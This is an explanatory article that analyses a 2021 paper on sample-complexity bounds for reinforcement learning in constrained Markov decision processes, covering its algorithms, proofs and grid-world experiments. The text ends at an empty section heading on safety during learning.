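# The sample complexity of reinforcement learning for constrained MDPs: the 2021 paper by HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura, Kalathil and Shakkottai

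## What problem does the paper pose, and what counts as solving it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and observing what follows. Its best-known successes are in games, where bad moves do no real harm. In a power grid or a radio network, some outcomes are unsafe, so a controller has to obtain a good reward while keeping several kinds of harm under fixed limits. In *Learning with Safety Constraints* (2021), HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues ask how many samples (observed moves from one state of the system to the next) a learner needs to find a way of acting that nearly achieves both. They find that N safety constraints raise this number only by a factor logarithmic in N, compared with the best known bounds for the same problem without constraints.

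The paper first appeared as a preprint in August 2020, with Aria HasanzadeZonuzy, Dileep Kalathil and Srinivas Shakkottai as authors. Archana Bura joined them in a later version. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the paper in its conference proceedings on 18 May 2021. All four authors worked in electrical and computer engineering at Texas A&M University. Kalathil studies the robustness, safety and adaptivity of learning algorithms meant for real engineering systems, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Kalathil addresses reinforcement learning challenges* (2023). Kalathil and Shakkottai co-direct the university's LENS Lab, which works on machine learning for networked systems. Bura completed a doctorate in 2023 on constrained reinforcement learning for wireless networks.

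The paper's examples reflect this background. A power system must keep its frequency within tolerable limits. A radio transmitter may send only so often, because interference and human safety require a cap on average radiated power. Such limits are also numerous, since every link in a network has a capacity and every data flow has a maximum delay its users will tolerate. If each new constraint greatly increased the data a learner needs, the method would be impractical for these systems, so the authors care how the number of samples grows with the number of constraints, N.

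### The constrained problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a task as a series of steps. At each step the system is in one of S states and the controller takes one of A actions. The action earns a reward, and the system moves at random to a next state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. It does not depend on earlier states or actions, and in this paper it is the same at every step. A run, or episode, begins in a fixed state s₀ and lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state at each step, and V(π) is the average total reward it earns over a run.

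A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds N kinds of cost. Each action in each state incurs some cost of every kind, Cᵢ(π) is the expected total cost of kind i over a run, and Lᵢ is the limit on it. The problem is then:

maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ Lᵢ for i = 1, …, N.

The costs can measure things other than money. A cost of 1 for every transmission makes Cᵢ the expected number of transmissions in a run, and a cost of 1 for every step that the grid spends outside its frequency band makes Cᵢ the expected number of such steps.

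### Why the usual method fails

Consider a task with a single step and two actions. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 0.3. A policy that takes the risky action with probability p has expected reward p and expected cost p, so the best choice is p = 0.3. A policy without randomness must either always take the risky action, which breaks the limit, or never take it, which has expected reward 0.

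For an ordinary MDP the standard method is backward induction. Let Wₕ(s) be the largest expected reward obtainable from state s between step h and the end of the run. The Bellman equation states that

Wₕ(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Wₕ₊₁(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and the sum runs over next states s′. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards, and in every state it yields one best action. In the example it compares 1 with 0 and picks the risky action every time.

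No adjustment based only on the state will fix this. Suppose the system reaches the choice in only half of all runs and otherwise ends in a harmless state with no cost. Taking the risk with probability p now has an expected cost of 0.5p, and the best p rises to 0.6, although the actions and their consequences have not changed. The right amount of risk in one state depends on how often the policy gets there and on the cost it incurs elsewhere. In *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*, a parallel paper on nearly the same problem, Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020) conclude more generally that the Bellman optimality equations do not hold under constraints and that backward induction therefore cannot be used.

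Another approach is to multiply the cost by a weight λ, subtract it from the reward, and solve the resulting ordinary MDP. The risky action then yields 1 − λ. If λ is below 1, the best policy always takes the risky action, and if λ is above 1, it never does. If λ is exactly 1, all policies tie, including those that break the limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that this is typical: with the right weights, the constrained optimum is among the best policies for the combined reward, but so are others that do not solve the original problem. Later primal-dual methods, which do use such weights, need some further technique to avoid this problem.

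Little randomness is needed. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* proves that, for problems with discounted rewards, M constraints require at most M actions beyond those of a policy without randomness. The example has one constraint and one extra action. Even so, randomness can be hard to justify, for instance in a self-driving car, and the same blog post mentions accountability and explainability. But ruling it out lowers the achievable reward and makes the problem harder to compute. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports that solving a CMDP with deterministic policies is NP-hard with just one constraint, so no efficient general method is known.

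### Solving a CMDP whose transition probabilities are known

With random policies allowed and P known, an efficient method does exist. It goes back to the control literature, and Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook is the usual reference. The method works with frequencies in place of actions. The occupancy measure μ(s, a, h) is the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step h. The expected total reward is the sum of μ(s, a, h) r(s, a) over all states, actions and steps, and each expected cost is the same sum with the cost cᵢ(s, a) in place of the reward. Both are linear in μ, so the whole problem becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation that standard software solves. In the appendix to the preprint, HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, number the steps from 0 to H − 1 and maximise the expected reward under four sets of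 conditions:

- for each i, the sum of μ(s, a, h) cᵢ(s, a) over all s, a and h is at most Lᵢ;
- for every state s and every step h after the first, Σₐ μ(s, a, h) equals the sum of P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′, h − 1) over all s′ and a′;
- at step 0 the start state s₀ has total probability 1 and every other state has 0;
- no μ(s, a, h) is negative.

The second condition requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability that flows into it from the previous step. This links all states and steps, which backward induction could not do for the costs. The policy's probability of taking action a in state s at step h is μ(s, a, h) divided by the sum of μ(s, b, h) over all actions b. The one-step example has two unknowns that add up to 1. The program makes the unknown for the risky action as large as the limit permits, giving 0.3 and 0.7.

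The program has S × A × H unknowns, and each further safety limit adds only one line, so extra limits require little more computation. How much more data they require is a separate question, because the conservation condition includes P, which the learner does not know.

### What the learner has to deliver

A learner with finite data cannot expect to find the exact optimum, and it may be unlucky in what it observes. The paper therefore asks for a PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct"), with a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ that the user chooses. Write π⋆ for the best policy that respects all the limits and π̂ for the policy that the algorithm returns. Under Definition 1 of the paper, the sample complexity of an algorithm is the number of samples it requires to achieve

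Pr[ V(π̂) ≥ V(π⋆) − ε and Cᵢ(π̂) ≤ Lᵢ + ε for every i = 1, …, N ] ≥ 1 − δ.

All N + 1 statements must hold together, with a single failure probability covering all of them. Older definitions covered only the reward. The tolerance ε is measured in total reward or cost over a run, so ε = 1 is a small error when H is 1,000 but too large to be useful when H is 2. In the one-step example with ε = 0.05, any p from 0.25 to 0.35 would pass. At p = 0.35, π̂ earns more than π⋆ because it may exceed the limit by up to ε, while π⋆ must keep to it.

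The paper assumes that the sets of states and actions are finite and that each immediate reward and cost lies between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the learner knows the rewards and costs and has to learn only P. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues call the extension to unknown rewards and costs straightforward. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, agree that learning them is easier than learning P and does not change the leading terms of the sample count. Finally, at least one policy must satisfy all the constraints in the true system, since otherwise the problem has no solution.

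Definition 1 lets every cost exceed its limit by ε, which the later literature calls relaxed feasibility. Strict feasibility requires the same near-optimal reward but allows no excess, so Cᵢ(π̂) ≤ Lᵢ. The difference matters even when ε is small, because a learner with an imperfect estimate of P cannot tell a cost of 0.300 from one of 0.301. To be safe, it has to aim below the limit, which is possible only if some policy's cost is below the limit. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, measure the available margin by the Slater constant ζ, the largest amount by which any policy can stay under the limit. In the one-step example ζ is 0.3, because the safe action has zero cost. The 2021 paper needs no such margin, because its assumption holds even when the only feasible policies have costs exactly at the limit.

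The number of samples also depends on how the learner may collect them. A generative model is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses, as often as it asks. In online learning, the learner runs a policy from s₀ and sees only the states that the policy reaches. The paper gives an algorithm for each case, Optimistic-GMBL for the simulator and Online-CRL for online learning. The authors want an online algorithm because some states may be out of reach until a suitable policy leads there, and others may be too dangerous to sample often. The sample counts for the two cases are in different units, since a call to the simulator yields one transition and an online episode yields H.

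### What the guarantee leaves out

Definition 1 applies to the policy that learning produces and doesn't limit costs during learning. The authors acknowledge that a learner will violate constraints while it gathers data, and they give this as a reason to keep the number of samples low, which reduces the harm but doesn't bound it. Work on safety during learning has a stricter requirement. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, every policy the learner runs must meet the expected-cost limit.

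A more basic gap is that all the costs are averages over runs. Suppose a policy has a cost of 10 in one run out of 100 and a cost of 0 in the rest. Its expected cost is 0.1, so it satisfies a limit of 0.1 even though one run in 100 is a disaster. Choosing a smaller δ does not help, because δ is the chance that unrepresentative data led to a bad policy, not a measure of how much a finished policy's runs vary.

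An expected-cost limit restricts single runs to some degree, and a careful choice of cost makes this restriction useful. If every step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, at most one run in 100 will enter an unsafe state, because the probability of entering one cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar proof and notes that the condition is sufficient for a limit on the probability but not equivalent to one. The condition can be much too strict. For example, a policy that enters the unsafe region once in 1,000 runs but then stays for 20 steps would fail. Relaxed feasibility also weakens the guarantee. With ε = 0.05, it would permit unsafe states in up to 6 per cent of runs, so ε has to be small relative to the limit.

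The direct alternative is a chance constraint, which caps the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a threshold. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies this version and describes it as harder because feasibility depends on rare events rather than an average. According to *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the computational hardness that comes with deterministic policies remains for every type of constraint other than expectation, even when policies may be random. These difficulties partly explain why so much of the theory is limited to expected costs.

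How much the gap matters depends on the application. An expected cost describes the cap on radiated power well, because that cap is itself an average. It is a poor substitute for the limit on a power grid's frequency, which has to stay in its band all the time. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues acknowledge in their Broader Impact section that their approach "does not provide sample-path constraints", meaning limits that hold in each run, so the system could spend a small fraction of the time in harmful states. In a power system, they write, this might be completely unacceptable and could trip hard fail-safes such as breakers. They add that a policy is only as good as the environment it was trained in, and that policies optimal in training can violate basic truths that any human operator knows.

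## How does the algorithm with a simulator work, and why does its guarantee hold?

A learner with a simulator can ask about any state and action, so it can gather all its data first and plan once at the end. Optimistic-GMBL (Optimistic Generative Model Based Learning), the simpler of the two algorithms that HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues propose, works this way. It takes ε and δ as inputs and has four steps:

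1. Call the simulator n times for each of the S × A pairs of a state and an action.
2. Estimate each transition probability by its observed frequency, so that P̂(s′ | s, a) is the number of times s′ followed, divided by n.
3. Put a confidence interval around each of the S²A estimates.
4. Search over all policies and all transition probabilities inside the intervals for the combination with the highest expected reward that keeps every expected cost within its limit, and return the policy.

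### Why the estimate alone is not enough

Skipping the intervals and planning with P̂ as if it were exact can fail, because the estimated CMDP may have no solution, as HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues point out. This problem doesn't arise without constraints, since every estimated MDP has an optimal policy.

Suppose a run contains a single decision, entering a bad state has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.10. The safest action leads to the bad state with true probability 0.10, so the problem is only just feasible. The learner calls the simulator 1,000 times for this action and lands in the bad state 120 times, a count that high being about a 1-in-50 event. The estimate is therefore 0.12, every policy appears to break the limit, and a planner that relies on P̂ finds no policy to return. No matter how large n is, the estimate exceeds the limit about half the time, because the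 limit equals the lowest achievable cost.

### The confidence intervals

Let δ_P be the failure probability that the algorithm allows for a single interval, and write L for the natural logarithm of 4/δ_P. The interval extends a distance β(s, a, s′) on either side of P̂(s′ | s, a), where β is the smaller of two widths:

- the Hoeffding width, √(L / 2n);
- the empirical Bernstein width, √(2P̂(1 − P̂)L / n) + 2L / 3n.

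Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each observation is 0 or 1, so its width is the same for every transition. The Bernstein width depends on the estimated variance, P̂(1 − P̂), which is small for rare transitions. With n = 1,000 and δ_P = 0.05, a transition with P̂ = 0.01 has a Hoeffding width of 0.047 and a Bernstein width of 0.012. The difference matters when S is large, because the probabilities of the S next states add up to 1, so most must be small.

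The paper takes its Bernstein width from Maurer and Pontil's *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009), but prints the last term with too small a constant. The term in the original theorem is 7·log(2/δ) / 3(n − 1), about three and a half times as large. The error makes the interval too narrow for very rare transitions. A next state with probability just above 2L/3n fails to appear in n calls with probability about (δ_P/4)^(2/3), which exceeds δ_P whenever δ_P is below 1/16. Restoring the larger term fixes this without changing how the sample count grows, because the term shrinks like 1/n.

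In the example with one decision, the printed formula with δ_P = 0.05 gives a width of 0.033, so the interval runs from 0.087 to 0.153. Because it contains the true value of 0.10, the problem has a solution again. In general, if every interval contains the true probability, the best feasible policy π⋆, paired with the true P, satisfies all the limits, so the search in step 4 has at least one candidate.

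Vaswani and colleagues avoid this problem without intervals by planning with the plain estimate and loosening the limit by 3ε/8. With ε = 0.1, the limit in the example becomes 0.1375, which the estimate of 0.12 satisfies.

### What optimism costs

The search in step 4 is optimistic about costs as well as rewards, so the returned policy may exceed a limit. In the example, the search can set the safest action's probability of reaching the bad state to 0.087, which appears to leave 0.013 of room under the limit. Suppose a second action earns more reward but always leads to the bad state. The best solution then takes this action with probability about 0.015. Its true expected cost is 0.985 × 0.10 + 0.015 × 1, or about 0.113, so the policy breaks the limit even though every interval contains the true probability.

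*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that shares four of its five authors with the 2021 paper, notes this problem: a policy can meet the limit in the optimistic model and break it in the true one. Its method adds a penalty to each estimated cost, larger for states and actions with little data, so that planning is pessimistic about costs and optimistic about everything else. This approach requires a known starting policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. The example has no such policy, since even the safest action has a cost exactly at the limit.

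### Optimistic planning as a linear program

When P is known, the occupancy measure μ(s, a, h) turns a CMDP into a linear program. When P is unknown, the condition that probability flows correctly from one step to the next contains the product P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a, h), in which both factors are now unknown. The extended linear program (ELP) replaces the product with a single variable:

q(s, a, s′, h) = P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a, h).

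Here q is the probability that, at step h, the system is in state s, the policy takes action a, and the system moves to s′. Summing q over s′ gives μ, so the expected reward and costs are linear in q. The flow condition also becomes linear, since it requires the total of q over all moves into a state at one step to equal the total over all moves out of that state at the next step.

The intervals remain. The transition probability is now the ratio of q(s, a, s′, h) to Σ_y q(s, a, y, h), where y runs over all next states, and this ratio must lie between P̂ − β and P̂ + β. Multiplying through by the denominator gives two linear inequalities:

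q(s, a, s′, h) ≤ (P̂(s′ | s, a) + β(s, a, s′)) · Σ_y q(s, a, y, h),

q(s, a, s′, h) ≥ (P̂(s′ | s, a) − β(s, a, s′)) · Σ_y q(s, a, y, h).

They are linear because P̂ and β are fixed numbers once sampling is over. The need for linearity restricts the choice of interval. *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Brunskill, 2015), from which the paper adapts much of its proof, also requires the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) of a candidate probability p to be close to the estimated one. That condition is not linear in p, but this is not a problem in Dann and Brunskill's setting, which has no constraints and allows planning by backward induction. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues drop the condition and accept some extra error terms.

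The solution q gives both a policy and an optimistic model P̃. The policy follows from μ as it does for a known CMDP, and P̃ is the ratio above. P̃ may differ from step to step, although the true P does not, because requiring it to be the same at every step would add a nonlinear constraint. The ELP therefore searches a larger set of models than the paper defines, which is harmless because the set still contains the true model. Dann and Brunskill make the same relaxation for the same computational reason.

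For the amount of computation, the paper refers to Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020). Their *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* counts on the order of S²AH variables and as many constraints, which is S times the size of the program for a known CMDP. With 25 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this means 25,000 variables instead of 1,000. Efroni and colleagues also describe a form of optimism that needs less computation. It keeps the estimated P̂ and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each cost. This returns the program to its ordinary size but worsens the lower-order terms of their guarantee.

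### What Theorem 1 promises

Theorem 1 states that for any δ between 0 and 1 and any ε below (2/9)√(H/S), the returned policy π̂ satisfies the PAC guarantee of Definition 1 if the total number of simulator calls is at least

(256/ε²) · S² · A · H³ · log(12(N + 2)SAH/δ).

The algorithm divides the calls equally among the S × A pairs and sets δ_P = δ / (12(N + 2)S²AH).

### Why the guarantee holds

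**The true model lies in the intervals.** Each of the S²A intervals misses its true probability with probability at most δ_P. The chance that at least one misses is no more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − S²Aδ_P.

Suppose that they are all correct, and let a tilde mark quantities computed in the optimistic model P̃. Then π⋆ and the true P are a feasible pair for the ELP, which maximizes reward, so Ṽ(π̂) ≥ V(π⋆). The ELP's constraints also ensure that C̃ᵢ(π̂) ≤ Lᵢ for every i. If the reward and each cost of π̂ differ by at most e between P̃ and P, then V(π̂) ≥ V(π⋆) − e and Cᵢ(π̂) ≤ Lᵢ + e.

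The printed proof is less direct: it compares π̂ and π⋆ inside the optimistic model and uses Ṽ(π⋆) ≤ Ṽ(π̂). This inequality can fail because π⋆ may violate a constraint under P̃ and so may not be a candidate there. The direct comparison, which the paper uses for its online algorithm, avoids this problem. The indirect proof also doubles the error in the reward, so the paper sets ε = 2e.

**The gap between two models is a sum of one-step errors.** Imagine a run that follows P̃ up to some step and P from then on. Moving the switch by one step changes the expected reward only through the one transition where the models differ. Adding up these changes gives, for any policy π,

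V(π) − Ṽ(π) = Σₕ Ẽ[ Σ_{s′} (P(s′ | sₕ, aₕ) − P̃(s′ | sₕ, aₕ)) · Vₕ₊₁(s′) ].

Here Vₕ₊₁(s′) is the expected reward from s′ onwards in the true model, and Ẽ averages over the states and actions that π reaches under P̃. The same identity holds for each cost.

**Cauchy–Schwarz brings in √S.** Since P and P̃ lie in the same interval, they differ by at most about √(8P(1 − P)L/n), plus smaller terms. Let m be the average of Vₕ₊₁ over next states under P. Subtracting m from Vₕ₊₁ changes nothing, because P and P̃ both sum to 1. The one-step error is then at most

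√(8L/n) · Σ_{s′} √P(s′ | s, a) · |Vₕ₊₁(s′) − m|.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a sum of S terms by √S times the square root of the sum of their squares. Here the squares add up to σₕ², the variance of the next state's value, so the one-step error is at most σₕ√(8SL/n).

This step produces the S² in the theorem. Because the error is proportional to √(S/n), n must be proportional to S, and the algorithm makes n calls for each of the S × A pairs. If the value function were fixed before sampling, one could avoid the √S by treating the weighted sum of errors as a single average, in which the errors for different next states partly cancel. But the policy π̂ depends on the data, and so does its value function. Bounding each transition probability separately gives a guarantee for every policy and every value function at once, but it adds the extra factor of S. Analyses without constraints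 avoid this factor by using the Bellman equation to characterise the optimal policy, an approach that HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues consider unavailable for CMDPs. Vaswani and colleagues later removed the extra factor by a different method.

**The bound on total variance reduces the number of samples by a factor of H.** The gap is at most √(8SL/n) times the expected sum of σₕ over the run. A single σₕ can be of order H, since up to H units of reward may depend on one transition. They cannot all be that large, because if one transition determines nearly all of a run's reward, the others have little effect on it. Dann and Brunskill proved, for problems with a fixed horizon, that the expected values of σₕ² add up to the variance of the total reward. This variance is at most H², because the total lies between 0 and H. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again, over the H steps, bounds the expected sum of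 the σₕ by √H · H, or H^(3/2). The number of samples needed grows with the square of this bound, so it contains H³. Bounding each σₕ separately by H would give a sum of H² and therefore H⁴ in the number of samples.

The smaller terms shrink at least as fast as n^(−3/4). According to the proof, once n is at least 2592·S²H²L they no more than double the bound, which becomes

e = √(32·S·H³·log(4/δ_P) / n).

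The paper's Lemma 2 omits the logarithm from this bound, but the proof of Theorem 1 includes it. Setting ε = 2e gives n = 128·SH³L/ε². This n is at least 2592·S²H²L exactly when ε is at most (2/9)√(H/S), which explains the range in the theorem. A user who would accept a larger ε still has to run the algorithm with an ε in this range. The constant 256 appears because L = log(48(N + 2)S²AH/δ) is less than twice the logarithm in Theorem 1.

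**A union bound puts N inside the logarithm.** The argument has to hold for the reward and all N costs. The paper assigns each comparison a failure probability of 3S²AHδ_P. It counts each cost once and the reward twice, because the argument for the reward goes through π⋆, so the total is 3(N + 2)S²AHδ_P. To keep this total fixed as N grows, δ_P must shrink in proportion to 1/(N + 2). But n depends on δ_P only through log(4/δ_P), so dividing δ_P by 1,000 adds just 6.9 to the logarithm.

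This last union bound is more conservative than necessary. After the first step, the rest of the proof is algebra that holds for any reward or cost with values between 0 and 1, as long as the intervals contain the true probabilities. One event of probability at least 1 − S²Aδ_P therefore covers the reward and all the costs together, so the algorithm could set δ_P = δ/(S²A), which doesn't depend on N. The extra factor of S, which comes from covering every value function, already covers the constraints. This depends on the paper's assumption that the learner knows the costs. If it had to estimate them, each new constraint would add estimates that could fail, and Vaswani and colleagues note that a union bound then adds a factor of log(N + 1).

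### The budget in numbers

The larger grid world in the paper's experiments has S = 25 and A = 4. This example uses those values with H = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which are illustrative and not from the paper. The theorem applies because ε is below the required limit of (2/9)√(10/25), or about 0.14. The factor in front of the logarithm is 25,600 × 625 × 4 × 1,000 = 6.4 × 10¹⁰.

| Constraints | Logarithm | Simulator calls |
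|---|---|---|
| 1 | log(720,000) ≈ 13.49 | 8.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 1,000 | log(240,480,000) ≈ 19.30 | 1.2 × 10¹² |

With a thousand constraints, the algorithm needs 43 per cent more samples than with one. It would take more than two million constraints to double the number of samples needed for one. By comparison, halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 4, and doubling H multiplies it by about 8.4. With the simpler choice of δ_P, roughly 4 × 10¹¹ calls to the simulator would be enough for any number of constraints.

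Even for this small system with one constraint, the algorithm needs 8.6 billion simulator calls for each state-action pair, enough to estimate every transition probability to within about 0.00003. At a million transitions per second, sampling all the pairs would take ten days, or fourteen with 1,000 constraints. The budget is an upper bound that covers the least favourable transition probabilities, so a particular system may need far fewer samples.

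## What changes when the learner can gather data only by acting?

Without a simulator, the learner sees only the states that its policies reach from s₀. Online-CRL (Online Constrained-RL), the second algorithm of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, therefore alternates between planning and acting. Before each episode, it rebuilds the confidence intervals and solves the ELP as in the simulator method, but replaces n with n(s, a), the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s. It then runs the resulting policy for H steps and adds the observed transitions to the counts.

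Optimism leads the learner to explore without an explicit rule for exploration. The interval around a rarely tried action is wide, so the program can use a model in which the action leads somewhere good, and the policy then tries it. If that model is wrong, the new data narrow the interval and the policy eventually stops taking the action.

### What Theorem 2 states

Theorem 2 covers any ε and δ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, all but about

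(S²AH²/ε²) · log((N + 1)/δ)

episodes use a policy whose reward is within ε of the optimum and whose costs exceed no limit by more than ε. "About" hides further logarithms of S, H and 1/ε.

This guarantee limits the number of bad episodes but does not determine when they occur, so unlike Definition 1, it does not identify a policy to return. The algorithm stops only when every state-action pair has been visited a set number of times, which never happens if some state is unreachable. A user who wants one policy could run 20 times as many episodes as the bound and pick the policy from a randomly chosen episode, which would be bad at most 5 per cent of the time.

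An episode contains H transitions, so the bound amounts to S²AH³/ε² transitions, the same as for the simulator. By this measure, losing the simulator costs only logarithmic factors, but these are large. The end of the proof gives the number of bad episodes in full:

15,360 · (S²AH²/ε²) · (log₂ log₂ H)² · log₂²(4SH²/ε) · log₂²(8S²H²/ε),

times one more logarithm, which contains N + 1 and 1/δ. For the earlier example with 25 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and one constraint, this comes to 6.6 × 10¹⁸ episodes. That is 77 million times the simulator budget in transitions, or two million years at a million transitions per second. Going from one constraint to a thousand adds 15 per cent.

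### Importance and knownness

The learner cannot visit all state-action pairs equally often, so the proof has to show that its visits go to the pairs that matter. The proof uses two labels from Dann and Brunskill, each of which takes values 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

Each pair has an expected number of visits, w, in one episode under the current policy. The pair's importance measures w in multiples of a small threshold, ε/(4HS). The proof neglects pairs whose w is below this threshold, because S of them together can change the total reward or cost by at most ε/4.

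A pair's knownness is its number of past visits divided by the number needed, m·w, and rounded down to the scale, where m is proportional to SH²/ε². A pair that the policy visits once per episode needs m past visits to reach knownness 1. A pair that it visits in one episode out of 100 needs only m/100, because a rough estimate is enough for a pair visited so rarely.

An episode is good if, at every level of importance, at most κ pairs have knownness κ. So no important pair can have knownness 0, at most one per level can have knownness 1, and so on. For a pair with knownness κ, the ratio of w to past visits is at most 1/(mκ). With at most κ such pairs, κ cancels from the main error term, so the total error depends on the number of levels, which is logarithmic, rather than on the number of pairs. The choice of m then keeps the error in the reward and in each cost below ε.

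In any other episode, too many state-action pairs share the same level of importance and knownness, and the policy visits this group often. Each pair can receive only about 3mκw visits before its knownness rises and it leaves the group. So, with high probability, each combination of levels can account for at most 6SAm such episodes. Since m has a factor of SH²/ε², this bound has a factor of S²AH²/ε².

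The printed proof has two errors, which affect only logarithmic factors. It assumes that at most S state-action pairs with a positive w lie below the threshold, which may not hold when a policy is randomised. Kalagarla and colleagues correct for this by dividing the threshold by A. The proof also undercounts the interval updates by a factor of up to H, because it assumes that a pair receives H visits in each episode that changes its count.

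### Comparison with the unconstrained algorithm

Online-CRL follows UCFH, Dann and Brunskill's algorithm for problems without constraints. Let C be the largest number of states that can follow any one state-action pair. UCFH has at most about SACH²/ε² bad episodes, which becomes S²AH²/ε² if every state can follow every other. Theorem 2 gives Online-CRL the same bound with an extra factor of log(N + 1).

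Dann and Brunskill also proved a lower bound of order SAH²/ε² for algorithms that output a deterministic policy. In their hard example, the first step leads to one of many states at random. In each of these states, the learner picks an action that leads to either a good or a bad state for the rest of the episode, and one unknown action is slightly more likely to lead to the good one. The learner must find this action in most of these states. The upper bounds of UCFH and Online-CRL both exceed this lower bound by a factor of S in the worst case.

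Online-CRL solves a linear program to make a new plan before every episode, whereas UCFH makes a new plan only after the visits to some state-action pair have roughly doubled. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues present planning before every episode as an advantage because new data take effect sooner, but it requires far more computation. UC-CFH, the algorithm of Kalagarla and colleagues, keeps the UCFH schedule and would solve at most about 2,300 linear programs in the example.

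### Does a linear program cost extra samples?

Online-CRL and UC-CFH both drop the UCFH condition on standard deviations to keep their programs linear. Kalagarla and colleagues state that this makes the bound quadratic in C, so UC-CFH has up to SAC²H²/ε² bad episodes, whereas HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues state that dropping the condition does not worsen the bound. On a 5×5 grid where each move ends in the same square or one of its four neighbours, C² and S are both 25, so the two bounds are the same. If any state can follow any other, the UC-CFH bound is S times larger.

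The two proofs are nearly identical, and the difference comes from one term. Without the condition, the bound on the gap between two probabilities in the same confidence interval gains a term of order (L/n)^(3/4), where L is the logarithm in the interval. Ignoring logarithms, this term adds an error of about C·H^(5/4)/m^(3/4) over an episode to the main error of √(CH²/m). The added error is smaller than the main error once m exceeds about C²H.

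UC-CFH therefore needs m to be at least about CH²/ε² for accuracy and at least about C²H to control the extra term. Kalagarla and colleagues replace both with C²H²/ε², which is larger than either. Taking the larger of the two requirements instead gives a bound linear in C when ε is small, because the second requirement doesn't grow as ε shrinks.

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues handle the same term in their proof of Lemma 5 by choosing m "sufficiently large". They say they will show later that their m is large enough, but the proof doesn't include that step. Their value of m is large enough as long as S is below about 1,280·H·(log₂ log₂ H)²/ε², or 3.8 million states when H = 10 and ε = 0.1. So their claim holds for any problem small enough to solve this way.

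The extra term is avoidable. Kalagarla and colleagues show that the estimate p̂ and the true probability p satisfy √p̂ ≤ √p + c√(L/n) for a constant c, using only the fact that p lies in the interval. The optimistic probability p̃ also lies in the interval, so the same inequality holds with p̃ in place of p. Applying it directly to p̃ leaves terms of order √(p̃L/n) and L/n, as in the UCFH analysis. The UC-CFH bound is then linear in C for every ε up to 1.

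The UC-CFH bound also doesn't contain N, because Kalagarla and colleagues leave out the union bound over constraints. Theorem 2 doesn't need that union bound either, for the same reason as Theorem 1.

### Comparison with regret bounds

Efroni and colleagues measure learning by the total shortfall in reward over K episodes, called regret, and the total excess cost. Their algorithm OptCMDP plans with the same kind of linear program as Online-CRL. Both totals are at most of order √(S²AH⁴K), so their averages per episode fall below ε after about S²AH⁴/ε² episodes. On this basis, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues describe their bound as tighter by a factor of H².

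About one factor of H in that gap arises because Efroni and colleagues study a harder problem. They let the transition probabilities change from step to step, so the learner has H times as many to estimate. Without constraints, the known lower bound is of order SAH²/ε² episodes when the probabilities are fixed, and Liu and colleagues cite one of order SAH³/ε² when they may change.

Under Theorem 2, even a good episode may exceed a limit by ε, so the total excess can grow in proportion to K. Under OptCMDP's regret bound, the total grows only like √K, so the average excess per episode tends to zero. Efroni and colleagues count only positive excesses in this total, so safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones.

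### The experiments

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues tested both their algorithms on small grid worlds. The learner starts in a fixed square, chooses among four actions with partly random results, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within H steps. Two scenarios, on a 3×3 and a 5×5 grid, limit the number of moves to the right. The third, on a 3×3 grid, has a bad square that incurs a cost of 1, with a cost limit of 0, so the best policy avoids that square. The plots average 25 runs at each point and extend to 5,000, 12,000 and 7,000 samples respectively.

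Both algorithms reached the optimal reward, but Online-CRL consistently did better than the simulator method on both reward and constraint violation with fewer samples. HasanzadeZonuzy et al. attribute this to Online-CRL sampling the important state-action pairs often, while the simulator method calls the simulator just as often for squares that a good policy rarely enters. The theoretical bounds don't reflect this advantage.

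The experiments provide little evidence about the theorems. Each scenario had one constraint, so the experiments did not test how the number of samples depends on N. The sample sizes are also far smaller than those in the theorems. On the 5×5 grid, 12,000 samples give the simulator method 120 calls per pair, against 8.6 billion under Theorem 1 with the illustrative values used above. With 120 calls, the theorem's intervals could extend as far as 0.27 on either side of an estimate, too wide for a useful guarantee. The algorithms did well because these grids are much easier than the worst case.

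### Staying safe while learning

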